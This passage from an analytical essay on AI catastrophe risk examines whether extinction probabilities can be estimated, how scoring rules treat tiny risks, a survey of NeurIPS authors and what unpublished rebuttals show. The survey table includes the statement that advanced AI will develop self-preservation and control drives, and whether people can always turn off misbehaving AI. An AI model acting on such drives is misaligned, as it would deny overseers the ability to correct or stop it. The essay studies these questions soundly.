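He also thought that scientists had a special duty to make clear where science ends. He complained that in the bitter argument over low-level radiation, neither the critics Gofman and Tamplin nor most of the nuclear scientists opposing them would quite admit that the question could not be resolved. If the question of AI catastrophe is trans-scientific, an expert who calls catastrophe ridiculous and one who calls it 99% certain both fail in that duty.

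Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position by asking how anyone could justify a probability of extinction. An insurer can look at past accidents involving similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters ranged from almost zero to 1%.

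A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't do much to show that their estimates of tiny risks are accurate, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing which was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from their scores.

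These arguments also count against confident low estimates, because a lack of similar cases undermines an estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 10%. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that an analysis of deaths caused by AI so far would probably produce a very low chance of extinction. But that figure would describe present technology, and the worry is about future systems.

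Narayanan and Kapoor think scoring treats overestimates and underestimates differently. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so they suspect that forecasters protect themselves by giving estimates that are too high. This is a fair point about the logarithmic score, but under the Brier score, saying 0.01% when the truth is 1% adds exactly as much to the average penalty as saying 1% when the truth is 0.01%.

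In one respect, a low risk estimate is harder to support than a moderate one. Weinberg says that no finite experiment can prove something completely harmless. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 0.1%, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A few failures in the first hundred trials would show that the rate is well above 0.1%. People who dismiss the risk from superintelligence need something like the long run of trials without failure, but they have no trials.

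Narayanan and Kapoor avoid most of this problem by not offering their own probability. But they also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. A reader of the essay asks how they can be so sure if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They could answer that the direction of an effect is sometimes easier to know than its size. A driver can know that a seat belt helps without knowing the chance of a crash. But people who want restrictions can say the same about their own proposals, so the two sides would have to argue about each policy in detail.

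The essay recommends policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader suggests adding that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Weinberg's account of Soviet reactors shows why that addition matters. Soviet engineers considered a catastrophic accident in their pressurised water reactors "incredible" and built them without the containment shells that American reactors had. Shortly before Weinberg wrote, they changed their minds and added shells to newer reactors. A shell is worth having if the engineers might be wrong, though Weinberg also observed that safety systems had come to dominate the design of American reactors.

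### Whether expertise can replace review

Over decades of research, LeCun's judgement about machines has survived a great deal of criticism, but that criticism was of his technical work, so it may not substitute for a review of his claims about catastrophic risk. If neither side can prove its case, whether to trust the people who know most about AI depends partly on whether experts in machine learning have also studied the arguments about catastrophe.

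Field tried to measure this. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the results.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
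|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
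| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The survey offers little expert support for dismissing catastrophic risks. At least one respondent in five must have agreed both that these risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These respondents think that others exaggerate a real problem, not that the problem is absurd.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. Respondents who knew the vocabulary also tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared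 with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. He calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23. Squaring that shows that the two answers share about 5% of their variation.

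The safety researchers may account for part of even that correlation. They know the terms, they are much more worried than everyone else, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. Recalculating the correlation without them would be worthwhile. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

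Field's survey included a small experiment that randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because reading for under five minutes is a poor substitute for studying a subject. Testing vocabulary can also underestimate what people know. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most of them barely knew the technical term for the idea.

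Field acknowledges the small sample and low response rate, and says people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Only 87 respondents reached the last part of the survey. He also compares scepticism about AI safety to scepticism about climate science and says it "could be catastrophic", though he adds that undue alarm could also do harm. That comparison assumes part of what is in dispute, because scepticism can be catastrophic only if the danger is real. His definition of scepticism also includes ordinary doubt, which helps researchers find mistakes in the case for catastrophe.

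The survey gives some reason to doubt that expertise in machine learning can replace review, because an expert may never have encountered the main opposing arguments. A referee would ask an author to address them. But we can learn little about LeCun from the survey, because he has debated those arguments in public for years. A referee could still press him to answer them one at a time.

### How much silence shows

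The value of a missing paper as evidence depends on how likely it was that someone would have published one. Suppose a listener thinks a particular dismissal is as likely to rest on a sound argument as on an unsound one. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a sound argument would have led to a reviewed paper with probability 0.6 and an unsound one with probability 0.3. A sound argument then leaves no paper 40% of the time and an unsound one 70% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the argument is sound is

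0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 36%

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Situation | Chance of a paper if sound | Chance of a paper if unsound | Belief in soundness after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts usually publish good arguments on the subject | 0.60 | 0.30 | 36% |
| The same, but the search misses one paper in five | 0.60 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Hardly anyone publishes on the subject | 0.10 | 0.08 | 49% |
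| People with good arguments find them too obvious to write up | 0.20 | 0.30 | 53% |

The last row represents the sceptics' point that nobody refutes every speculation. If they are right about how experts behave, silence counts very slightly in their favour. The third row is probably closest to LeCun's situation in 2023, before the main machine learning conferences had tracks for position papers. A missing paper means somewhat more now that those tracks exist. The first row may be more realistic for a philosopher who writes about AI for a living.

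Repeating the calculation for every sceptic who did not publish would be a mistake, because it assumes that they decided independently. If ten people had made the same argument and none had published it, the numbers in the first row would reduce the probability that the argument is sound to about 0.4%. But these sceptics had the same few venues and the same weak incentives, so the tenth person's failure to publish adds very little evidence beyond the first's.

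Even in the first row, the search changes the estimated risk only modestly, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose the listener would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% if the dismissal were sound and at 5%, their earlier estimate, if it were not. Before the search, they give the dismissal a 50% chance of being sound, so their overall estimate is 2.55%. After the search, that chance falls to 36% and the estimate rises to about 3.2%.

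A speaker's failure to answer a direct question is usually better evidence than a missing paper. Someone who replies in print to a critic already has a venue and readers, and has found the time to write. If 90% of people with a good answer would give it, and 30% of people without one would offer something that looked like an answer, a reply that doesn't address the objection lowers the probability that the person has a good answer from 50% to 12.5%. Etzioni's response to Dafoe and Russell, for example, didn't address their objection that his survey had never asked about a threat.
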